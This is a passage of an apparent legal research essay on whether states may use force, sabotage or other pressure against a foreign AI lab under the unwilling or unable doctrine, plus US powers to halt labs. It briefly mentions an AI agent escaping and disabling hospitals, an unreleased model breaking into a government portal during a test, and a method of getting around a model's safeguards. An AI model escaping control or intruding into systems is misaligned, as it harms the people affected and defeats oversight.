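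The unwilling or unable test rests on a different claim, that a victim state may use force inside a host state that has done nothing wrong. The victim's justification is the attack it has suffered, and its target is the group that attacked it. Turkey relied on this claim in 1995, when it was fighting the PKK, a Kurdish armed group based in northern Iraq. It told the Security Council that it could not ask Iraq to meet its obligations there because Iraq had lost control of the area, and that Turkey could therefore act itself. Under this reasoning, a blameless government may have to accept air strikes on its territory, but it does not necessarily owe the victim anything.

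American officials have applied all of these ideas to Afghanistan, which helps explain the confusion. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2006 that the United States could use force against the Taliban because they had been unwilling to stop al-Qaeda. But as most of its supporters now describe it, the unwilling or unable test permits force against the group, not against the host state's government. The United States overthrew the Taliban government, which is easier to justify if al-Qaeda's attack counted as the Taliban's own.

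### How the test is supposed to work

Deeks found that states had been using the words "unwilling or unable" for decades with almost no discussion of what they meant. She collected two centuries of cases in which one state had used force against a third party on another's territory, and drew six factors from them, mainly using the reasons the attacking states gave. She then applied the factors to the raid of 1 March 2008 in which Colombia bombed a camp of the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, just inside Ecuador and killed the group's second-in-command, Raúl Reyes.

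The victim state should first seek the host's consent, as Turkey did in the 1980s when Iraq agreed to let it pursue Kurdish fighters across the border. If the host refuses, the victim should propose a joint operation. Colombia did neither, and Ecuador protested that Colombia should have asked. The victim should also weigh the threat, including the group's size, the rank of the people present and how soon an attack might come. The FARC had about 10,000 members and had carried out 349 attacks in 2007.

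Without consent, the victim has to ask the host to deal with the group and give it reasonable time to do so. Deeks reports that nearly every state that publicly defended such an operation said it had made this request. Asking ensures that the host knows about the problem, and the reply is useful evidence of its intentions. Deeks allows an exception where asking would be futile or would alert the target. The United States relied on something like this exception in 2011, when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling the Pakistani government, whose intelligence services it did not trust. But she wants the exception kept narrow, and notes that the United States made demands even of the Taliban.

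The victim must then assess whether the host controls the area and has the forces to act. This was easy to judge when the United States invaded part of Cambodia in 1970 to attack North Vietnamese bases, because Prince Sihanouk had already admitted that he could not remove them. Ecuador was harder to judge. It said that it had destroyed 47 FARC camps in 2007, which suggests that it was trying to act but also that there were many camps. In cases of doubt, the victim should accept a plan the host offers, and should not expect it to catch every fighter, since no state could promise that.

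The host's past conduct matters too. A government that ignored earlier requests, or whose territory the group has often used for attacks, will probably do no better next time. Colombia's president, for example, counted about 40 FARC incursions from Ecuador in five years. Even so, Deeks says the victim state should make a new request, and should hesitate to rely on the old record if the host has since changed its government or improved its army.

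She concludes that these steps would have made Colombia examine the facts more systematically, but that it might still have bombed the camp. That seems right, and it is the weakness of her scheme, because the victim state decides how much weight to give each factor. It can follow every step conscientiously and still reach the answer it wanted.

### Which states accept it

Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, collected official statements and later added entries up to 2019.

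| Position | Entries | States |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement | 10 | United States, Britain, Germany, Netherlands, Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey, Israel |
| Implicit endorsement | 3 | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous | 10 | France, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Colombia, Uganda, Rwanda, Ethiopia, India, and a group of Arab states |
| Objection | 6 | Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil, Mexico |

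These numbers overstate support for the test, because Chachko and Deeks classified each state by the closest it had ever come to accepting it. Russia used the test to justify bombing Chechen rebels in Georgia in 2002, but in 2014 it said that American strikes in Syria without Syrian consent would be aggression. Iran's president made a similar objection about Syria, although Iran had attacked armed groups in Iraq. South Africa's supporting statements all date from the apartheid era. The Czech defence ministry was unsure whether the test was part of customary law.

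Without those four, nine supporters remain, all of them NATO members or close American allies. Most developed their position during the campaign against Islamic State, which held a large part of Syria and had little international support. There may also be more objectors than the survey suggests, since Tsagourias cites statements that China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam made in 2021 as further evidence that the law is unsettled. The support of nine states, with many others silent, is a weak basis for a rule that binds every state, though the nine include several of the states most likely to use it.

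### Objections and replies

Mexico objects that Article 51 does not mention unwilling or unable states and that its drafters deliberately made it narrow. The International Court of Justice has also tended to treat self-defence as a response to attacks by states, notably in its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel built in the West Bank. Supporters reply that Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be. They see the test as part of the ordinary requirement that self-defence be necessary, because the victim has no need to use force against the group if the host will deal with it. Germany's constitutional court held in 2019 that extending self-defence to attacks by armed groups was at least a tenable reading of the Charter.

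Tsagourias rejects the test but defends most of the uses of force that states justify with it. He objects that nobody has defined "unwilling" or "unable", and that supporters cannot explain why one state's failings entitle another to use force on its territory without consent. In his view, an armed attack is a matter of fact, and the right to respond exists whoever carried it out, which justifies force against the attacking group. Under Article 21 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a lawful measure of self-defence is not wrongful. He argues that this excuses incidental violations of the host state's sovereignty, even though the host attacked nobody.

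This approach is tidier than the test, but it has gaps. The Commission left open how Article 21 affects third states, and the host is a third state. Tsagourias also has to argue that such strikes usually violate only the host's sovereignty and not the Charter's ban on force, a distinction that host governments may not accept. He deliberately leaves aside the requirement of necessity. A court applying that requirement would have to ask whether the host could and would have stopped the group, which amounts to applying the unwilling or unable test.

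Another objection is that strong states use the doctrine against weak ones. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, cite scholars who write of "bombable geographies", meaning places where other states have come to see air strikes as normal. The survey partly supports them, since its host states include Syria, Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, is an exception, and the United States was the host state in 1837.

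Deeks concedes that her factors favour states willing to use force, because she took them mainly from those states' own explanations. She replies that a more detailed test would restrain the same states better than a vague one. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh also discuss proposals to protect host states that are trying but failing, by tying any defensive action to cooperation with them and help in rebuilding their institutions. That would be fairer, but a state under attack may not want to wait while its neighbour rebuilds.

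Critics also call the test circular, because the state that wants to strike judges whether the host has failed. A host that denies the group is there looks unwilling, and one that admits the problem and asks for time looks unable. In 2002, Chechen rebels were sheltering in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. Georgia said it had given Russia details of its operations there, and the United States had begun training Georgian troops for them, but Russia bombed the area anyway. The United States condemned the bombing despite using the test itself.

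Deeks accepts that the victim must make the decision, but expects other governments to judge it afterwards. A state that rejected a plan most others thought reasonable would have trouble defending its attack. This restrains the attacker only if other governments are prepared to criticise it, which depends a good deal on how friendly they are with the host.

### Israel's strike in Qatar

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed a compound in Doha used by Hamas leaders who were taking part in ceasefire talks. The strike killed five lower-ranking Hamas affiliates and a member of Qatar's security forces, but apparently none of the five leaders Israel was targeting. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu accused Qatar of giving Hamas money and a safe haven, and warned other countries to expel terrorists.

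Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar* concludes that Israel's strike was unlawful, even though its author had championed the unwilling or unable test for more than twenty years. Qatar was plainly able to expel the Hamas leaders, so the case depended on whether it was unwilling. Israel had demanded their expulsion in the past, but there was no public sign that it had done so recently. It was negotiating with them through Qatar, and it struck while Hamas was preparing its answer to an American proposal. Unlike bin Laden, the leaders were not hiding. Israel could have ended the talks, demanded that Qatar expel the leaders, and waited for a reply.

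Qatar's own account is even more awkward for Israel. *Striking out* (Sharon, 2025) reports that Qatar insists Israel knew the Hamas leaders were there and had even requested their presence. Lawfare adds that Hamas had kept a political office in Qatar since 2012 with the tacit consent of the United States and Israel.

The Security Council condemned the attack in a statement that the United States supported. The German chancellor and the British prime minister, who often side with Israel, called it a violation of Qatar's sovereignty. Few practical consequences seem to have followed. Dozens of heads of state met in Doha on 15 September, but International Law Blog's *A Tale of Two Countries* (2025) describes their response as "withered".

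This doesn't show a general rejection of the test. The leaders' complaints were about sovereignty and the peace talks, and Qatar is an American ally that hosts the largest American base in the Middle East. The Council did not condemn Turkey's raids in northern Iraq in the 1990s. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh are more worried about future mediators, because fewer governments will offer to host negotiators if hosting them counts as harboring.

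### Pakistan and Afghanistan

For years, Pakistan has accused the Afghan Taliban of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate militant group that attacks targets in Pakistan. The Afghan Taliban deny it. In October 2025 they accused Pakistan of air strikes inside Afghanistan, and the two sides fought along the border. Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire, but Pakistan was bombing Afghanistan again in 2026.

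Pakistan has a better case on paper than Israel had in Qatar, because it has made the same demand many times and militants have kept attacking it. The Afghan Taliban also control their territory far more firmly than Iraq controlled its north in the 1990s, so the argument is mostly about whether they are willing to act. But outsiders can rarely check who is in the buildings that Pakistan hits. RFE/RL's *Pakistan Targets Afghan Border Regions With Another Round Of Air Strikes* reports that Pakistan based its attack of 1 October 2026 on "credible evidence" of militant activity. According to Reuters' *Pakistani airstrikes kill nine in Afghanistan, Taliban say* (2026), Pakistan claimed to have killed 22 "terrorists", while the Taliban said the strikes had hit three houses and killed nine people, including women and children.

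The Afghan Taliban have also begun to make the same kind of claim. In June 2026 they announced air strikes on Islamist militants' hideouts in two Pakistani provinces, according to Reuters' *Afghan forces struck militant hideouts in Pakistan, Taliban says* (2026). When Pakistan struck again in September, they called it "aggression" and promised to respond, according to Reuters' *Pakistan says it killed 28 militants, Taliban reports three civilian deaths* (2026). Deeks warned in 2012 that a host state that considered such a strike unlawful might use force in return, though she had found few cases of it. If both neighbours rely on the test, they can fight something close to a war while each maintains that it is only attacking militants the other has failed to stop.

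## What a threatened state may lawfully do about a foreign lab

A government that wanted to attack a foreign AI lab would probably base its legal case on counterterrorism, where states have long claimed a right to use force against private people on another country's territory. The comparison fits the lab poorly but fits its host state fairly well, since the host state may know about the danger and refuse to act.

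### From armed groups to AI labs

Self-defence requires an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Hendrycks and Khoja call a bid for dominance an act of war, but the International Court of Justice did not count even arming a rebel group as an armed attack. The requirement could be met after a lab's model had done serious harm. Deeks (2013), in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, extends the unwilling or unable test to foreign computers, and assumes that the victim has already suffered a cyberattack as damaging as a military one. In her example, Hezbollah uses servers in Turkey to disrupt an Israeli air force command centre, and two jets crash. If an escaped AI agent did the same, the lab's government could object that nobody had aimed it at Israel. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts would have rejected that argument, since they thought only the scale and effects of a cyber operation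 matter.

A company that sells software is hard to describe as a hostile group. Its staff are civilians, and they usually want foreigners as customers. The threatened state could reply that motives make little difference to the victims. *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) defines the doctrine as covering "persons" who pose an imminent danger, but the paper is about armed groups, and nearly all the governments that have used the doctrine have used it against such groups. A lab does not count as a hostile group unless it attacks someone deliberately, for instance by sabotaging a foreign competitor.

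Many lawyers accept that a state may use force before an armed attack if the attack is imminent. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra 2026) describes two views of imminence. The stricter view requires that the attack be about to happen, while the looser one requires only that the victim have a "last window of opportunity" to avert it. The looser view gives a country worried about AI its best argument because, as MIRI warns, the step from ordinary software development to a decisive weapon may be very short.

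Israel and the United States used the last-window argument when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and lawyers disagreed about whether it justified the strikes. One lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* objected that the site the Americans attacked had no weapons and would have none for months or years. D'Alessandra considers it unlawful for the two countries to have begun a larger campaign in February 2026, since neither had produced evidence of an imminent Iranian attack. Middle East Eye adds that imminence requires clear evidence of an intention to strike.

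The case for using force against an AI lab is much weaker than it was against Iran, which had highly enriched uranium and a long record of hostility to Israel. If the fear is that a lab will lose control of its model, nobody intends an attack. A training run could meet the looser test only if there were good evidence that the lab's government was about to use the model as a weapon.

The requirement that the host state have knowledge is much easier to meet, even before any harm occurs. Frontier labs announce many of their plans, and the threatened state could inform the host government of the rest in a diplomatic warning. The host government could reply that it knows a training run is coming but not that the run is dangerous, since experts disagree about that.

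A threatened state can easily demand that the host stop the lab, because the host knows where the company is and who runs it, but specifying what must stop is harder. MIRI points out that a better programming model will probably be better at AI research too, so a ban on one dangerous capability may become a ban on AI progress. A demand to postpone one named training run avoids most of this problem. Deeks notes that international law does not settle whether the victim state must make a request, but a state that never asked would struggle to show that it needed to use force.

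If a government says its law gives it no power over a lab, the threatened state could fairly call it unwilling rather than unable to act, because legislatures can change laws. Blum and Goldberg think this difference should decide who pays for damage. They base the right to enter another state's territory on necessity, by analogy with American private law, under which a captain may tie up at a stranger's dock in a storm but must pay for damage to the dock. A state that used force because its neighbour was unable to act would therefore owe compensation for damage to anything but legitimate targets. The requirement that the host be unwilling or unable can be met before any harm occurs, but a host with a serious alternative plan, such as inspecting the lab and monitoring the run, would have a good argument that it was neither.

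A host state's failure to act matters only once the threatened state has a right of self-defence. The unwilling or unable test helps to decide where a state may defend itself, but meeting the test does not make a training run an armed attack.

Another problem, raised in an essay in Just Security, is that a host state that has attacked nobody seems to keep its own right of self-defence. It might lose that right by consenting to the strike or by doing something wrong, or because the strike would prevent a much greater evil. The greater-evil argument suits AI fairly well, since an AI catastrophe could kill the host's citizens too. But the attacker would have to value those citizens' lives as much as its own people's, and according to the essay, the governments that use the test are unlikely ever to agree to that. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, the United States would therefore have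 a strong claim that it could lawfully respond with force.

### Pressure without force

Any state can protest or respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as withdrawing aid or recalling an ambassador. It does not have to show that the other state did anything wrong.

A threatened state may usually impose a chip embargo or ban dealings with the lab itself. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export restrictions, but they have an exception for essential security interests, which the United States invokes for its controls on chips sold to China. An embargo has little effect on a lab that already has the chips it needs.

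A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending an aviation treaty, that a state takes to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* set out the conditions. The other state must already have committed a wrong, and a private lab's conduct does not count unless it is attributable to that state. A duty to prevent an event, like the one in the Bosnian case, cannot justify a countermeasure until the event occurs, so a threatened state should base its countermeasure on a step its neighbour has already failed to take, such as carrying out an assessment or agreeing to consult. If the neighbour had no duty to take that step, the countermeasure is itself a wrongful act.

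Before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. In an emergency it can skip the announcement and the offer, but not the call to comply. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, which is hard to judge when the injury is a missing safety assessment. It must also be reversible as far as possible, stop once the other state complies, and involve no force or threat of force. Article 54 leaves open whether states that are not injured may also take countermeasures, so an alliance of worried states could not be sure that doing so would be lawful.

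Covert sabotage could narrowly meet these conditions. If the host state had a duty to license large training runs, ignored it, and then rejected a demand to comply, a cyber operation that paused a run without damaging anything might be a lawful countermeasure. The Commission accepts that countermeasures can cause companies to lose business, or even go bankrupt, as a side effect. But this operation would target the company directly, which is harder to defend.

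The sabotage that deterrence writers have in mind is less likely to qualify as lawful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes hackers quietly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The lab could not undo the damage unless it discovered it, in which case it could go back to an earlier saved version, as MIRI notes, and would lose only some time. Sabotage is easier to justify legally when the lab can recover easily, but it is then also a weaker deterrent.

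### The plea of necessity

Article 25 lets a state plead necessity for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". Unlike self-defence or a countermeasure, the plea does not depend on anything the other state has done. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and a state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger.

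In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. This is an encouraging precedent for drastic action against a private hazard, but a stranded tanker on the high seas is very different from a working data centre in another country.

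The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when Hungary argued that environmental dangers justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The court said a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found that the dangers Hungary feared did not meet this standard. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe would not meet it either while so many experts dispute them.

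Even with better evidence, the United States and China would have trouble using the plea, because each has contributed to the danger by letting its own labs race. A country with no frontier labs would be in a stronger position.

*Necessity in International Law* (Manton 2016) describes the plea of necessity as excusing the breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled" state. This fits a state that sabotages a foreign lab for fear that one country will use superintelligence to dominate another. It fits less well if the AI would kill everyone, since the host state would be imperilled too, although it would then also benefit from the sabotage.

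Necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not set it aside. The Commission treats the ban on aggression as such a norm. Necessity might therefore excuse a brief intrusion into a lab's network, but almost certainly not an airstrike. Article 27 leaves open whether the intruding state must pay for the damage.

### The Security Council and the use of force

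The UN Security Council can authorise measures that no state could lawfully take alone. It need only find a threat to the peace, as it did in 2014 over the Ebola outbreak in Africa. It could order a halt to a training run, impose sanctions or authorise force. But the United States, Britain and China could veto action against their own labs, so such action is realistic mainly against a lab in a small country without powerful allies.

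The best-known proposal to bomb data centres comes from a 2023 article in *TIME*, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. As MIRI recounts, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated it, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics sometimes unfairly quote the airstrike without mentioning the agreement, but the agreement would not make it lawful to strike a country that had not joined. The members would still need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

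Some cyberattacks also count as force, though The National (2026) calls this a legal grey area. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Some of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought Stuxnet did enough damage to count as an armed attack, which would have given Iran the right to respond with force. Corrupting a training run probably doesn't count as force, but wrecking thousands of chips or a power station probably does.

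Even a state acting in self-defence may attack a data centre only if it is a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Having once been used to train a military model is not enough, and in case of doubt the attacker must treat the building as civilian. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and people lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, consider the attacks likely war crimes because there was no public evidence that armed forces were using the buildings. A commercial training run would usually have the same protection, unless an army planned to use the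 data centre or the model running in it.

The main proposals therefore have very different legal footings.

| Measure | Legal footing before any harm |
|---|---|
| Protest, withdrawal of aid | Lawful |
| Chip embargo | Usually lawful, subject to trade treaties |
| Espionage | No general ban, but breaking into a network may violate sovereignty |
| Reversible sabotage of a training run | Possible as a countermeasure if the host state has already broken a duty; necessity is a long shot |
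| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably force, so unlawful without the Security Council or an imminent armed attack |
| Airstrike on a data centre | Unlawful without the Security Council or an imminent armed attack, and usually barred by the rules on targets as well |
| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | As for an airstrike, but harder to justify as necessary |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds destroying chip supply chains to the possible forms of sabotage. This would be harder still to justify if the chip factory were in a third country, because that country would have broken no obligation and would not be sheltering the lab.

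*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. Labs are usually advised to improve their security, which is good advice, but better security would also push a rival away from the only kind of sabotage with any legal basis.

### Sixty days' warning

Suppose state A learns that a private lab in state B will start a training run in 60 days, and believes the run could end in catastrophe. A warns B, and B replies that its law gives it no power to intervene.

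On day 1, A should send a formal note that names the lab and the run, sets out the evidence and asks for a postponement while experts from both countries examine the risk. A can tighten its controls on chip exports the same day. If A has labs planning similar runs, it should offer to delay those too, since otherwise B will ask why only its own company has to wait.

B's reply arrives on day 5. A can answer that weak domestic law is no excuse, as the arbitrators held in the *Alabama* case. It can then ask B to pass an emergency statute, or at least to put the request to the company. A can also cite the LaGrand case. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay Walter LaGrand's execution in Arizona, one day after Germany asked for the order. The federal government passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and Arizona executed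 him. The court later held that the United States had breached the order by not doing more, despite the federal government's limited power over the state.

By day 10, A can apply for a similar order if both countries have accepted the court's jurisdiction over the dispute. It would have to show a plausible right and a risk of irreparable harm, which is easier than proving its whole case. It can also take the matter to the Security Council. A could lawfully offer to pay the lab for the delay, which would probably cost less than a crisis. Most writing on deterrence omits this option.

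Around day 20, A has to decide whether B is in breach. If a treaty obliges B to license large runs or give notice of them, the answer may be clear, and A can announce countermeasures, such as suspending landing rights for B's airlines. If B has only the general duty to prevent harm, A can argue that B has already failed to take reasonable care, but B will reply that it has breached nothing because no harm has occurred. A would then be taking countermeasures at its own risk, so it would be safer to stay with embargoes and other acts of retorsion.

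From day 30 to day 50, A can increase pressure on B as long as it keeps offering to negotiate. It may not threaten to bomb the data centre, because threatening unlawful force is also unlawful. If B offers inspections or a smaller training run, A should take the offer seriously, if only because refusing would weaken any later claim that it had no alternative.

On day 59, A's officials may want to break into the lab's network and stop the run from starting. If B has broken a clear duty, a reversible interruption might qualify as a countermeasure. Otherwise A has to rely on necessity, which will probably fail because the catastrophe might come months after training starts, leaving A time to try other things. A's best hope would be to interrupt the run briefly, admit it afterwards and offer compensation.

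When the run starts on day 60, the legal position barely changes. A has still not suffered an armed attack, and a strike by A would entitle B to defend itself. If the model later escaped and began shutting down A's hospitals, A might gain a right to use force, but only if B could not or would not switch the machines off first. For two months A has had lawful ways to pressure B over its refusal, but no reliable lawful way to stop the run.

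### When survival is at stake

Many people will find that result absurd. If a training run might end a country's existence, its government will breach the UN Charter rather than let the run go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on this prediction. D'Alessandra reports that some scholars see the muted criticism of the 2026 war on Iran as a sign that other governments accept a right of "self-preservation", or regard some wars as illegal but legitimate.

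The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons offers some support for this. The court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. But it was considering how a state might defend itself, not whether it could attack a country that had not attacked it.

A survival exception is a problem because every rival could use it. If an American training run threatens China's survival, then a Chinese training run, or a Chinese plan to bomb American data centres, threatens America's. Each country would have a right to strike first and would be the only judge of its own danger. Germany relied on this kind of reasoning when it invaded Belgium in August 1914 and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law.

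Governments also misjudge threats to their survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, China tested a bomb in 1964, and both countries have survived. An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less about the programme it targeted. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, international inspectors lost access to the sites and could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025).

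None of this would stop a government that was certain it faced extinction, but most governments would be less certain, and for them illegality has practical consequences. In 2026 many American allies, unconvinced by the legal case for attacking Iran, refused to let the United States launch attacks from bases on their territory. D'Alessandra explains that states which help with an unlawful war risk becoming responsible themselves. A country planning to strike a foreign data centre might need other countries' airspace, bases or intelligence, and would have to persuade them that a company training a model had left it no choice but to attack.

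## Whether governments can halt their own AI labs

A government facing a demand to stop one of its labs may answer that it has no power to do so. Whether that is true depends on what it would have to stop. Stopping a release means keeping a finished model from customers or taking it away from them. Stopping a training run means interrupting the computation that produces a model. Stopping a company's research means ending the whole effort, including small experiments and the use of existing models to design better ones. A country that fears an intelligence recursion needs at least a halt to training and probably a halt to research, but most of governments' experience is with stopping releases. A government may also have the legal power to order a halt but be unable to enforce it.

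### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most capable models. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, a closely related model with weaker safeguards, was available only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

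The order did not cover American customers, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. It therefore switched both models off worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Its other models stayed online.

The two sides disagree about why the government acted. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

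On 26 June Commerce eased the order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter that let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

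Commerce had used export control law, which lets it require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and privately by sending an "is informed" letter. It had sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

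Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

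Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay answers that engineers can also work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs. It also points out that Commerce's letter cites a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applies it to foreigners from every country.

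No court settled these questions while the order was in force. Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June because its Canadian staff had lost access, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic chose to negotiate. A legally doubtful order was enough to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, so the United States would find it hard to claim to another country that it cannot stop a release.

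The order did not stop development, however. Anthropic's American employees could go on working with both models and training new ones. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that, in general, restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. The ban on foreign employees came closest to slowing it, and Rozenshtein worried that the ban might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Other labs carried on. Six days after the letter, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Australia's Medicare portal during a test, which no restriction on releases would have prevented.

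The government delayed the next big release without sending a letter. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at officials' request, and on 8 July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is probably right, though the president's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement for developing or releasing models.

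### Other American powers

Export law does little to help the US government stop a training run, because a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. The law usually proposed instead is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president make companies prioritize government orders, make them accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the power to prioritize orders well established and the others largely untested.

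*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests how a president might use Title I to slow or stop AI development. The government could allocate scarce chips only to labs that met its licensing conditions, or order labs that didn't meet them to prioritize other work. The memo calls this use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and concludes that a full licensing system for creating models would need new legislation.

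There is a precedent from the Second World War for the US government halting private work. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered inessential to close, so that miners and equipment could go to metals the war effort needed. It acted under a wartime statute that later served as a model for the Defense Production Act, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. But the country was at war, and the board wanted more copper. A president who gave a lab government work only to keep its chips busy would struggle to convince a judge that he was promoting national defence. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman within two months of his seizing the steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress.

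Title I may also lapse soon. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of a stopgap spending law, moved the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. The administration was still using the Act in October, when Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described awards for a gas pipeline and power lines. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would extend the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. This limit is modest because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

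The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions of the Act do not expire. One of them, section 708, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI's memo mentions agreements to pause training runs or limit how fast they grow. Anthropic has called for a global pause, so at least one lab might be interested. The other labs could refuse, but a government that had never proposed such an agreement could hardly claim to have tried everything.

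The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a worse fit. It lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, but only after he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American lab's own training run has little to do with foreign interests or threats, though a president might point to the lab's foreign investors. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its outputs arguably count. Federal judges relied on the same exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of his emergency tariffs, which he had also based on this Act. Rozenshtein reads the tariff ruling as a sign that judges distrust claims of vast power under ambiguous statutes.

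Regulators have stopped particular AI projects on narrower grounds. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, reached a settlement that required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from the pictures of users it had misled. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' posts when Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to, and went ahead about a year later. Both regulators objected to how a company had obtained its data, and a lab facing that objection can often continue with other data.

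Public funding gives a government some influence over research, but not over companies that can pay for their own, as frontier AI labs can. In October 2014 the United States paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily.

### What Congress could add

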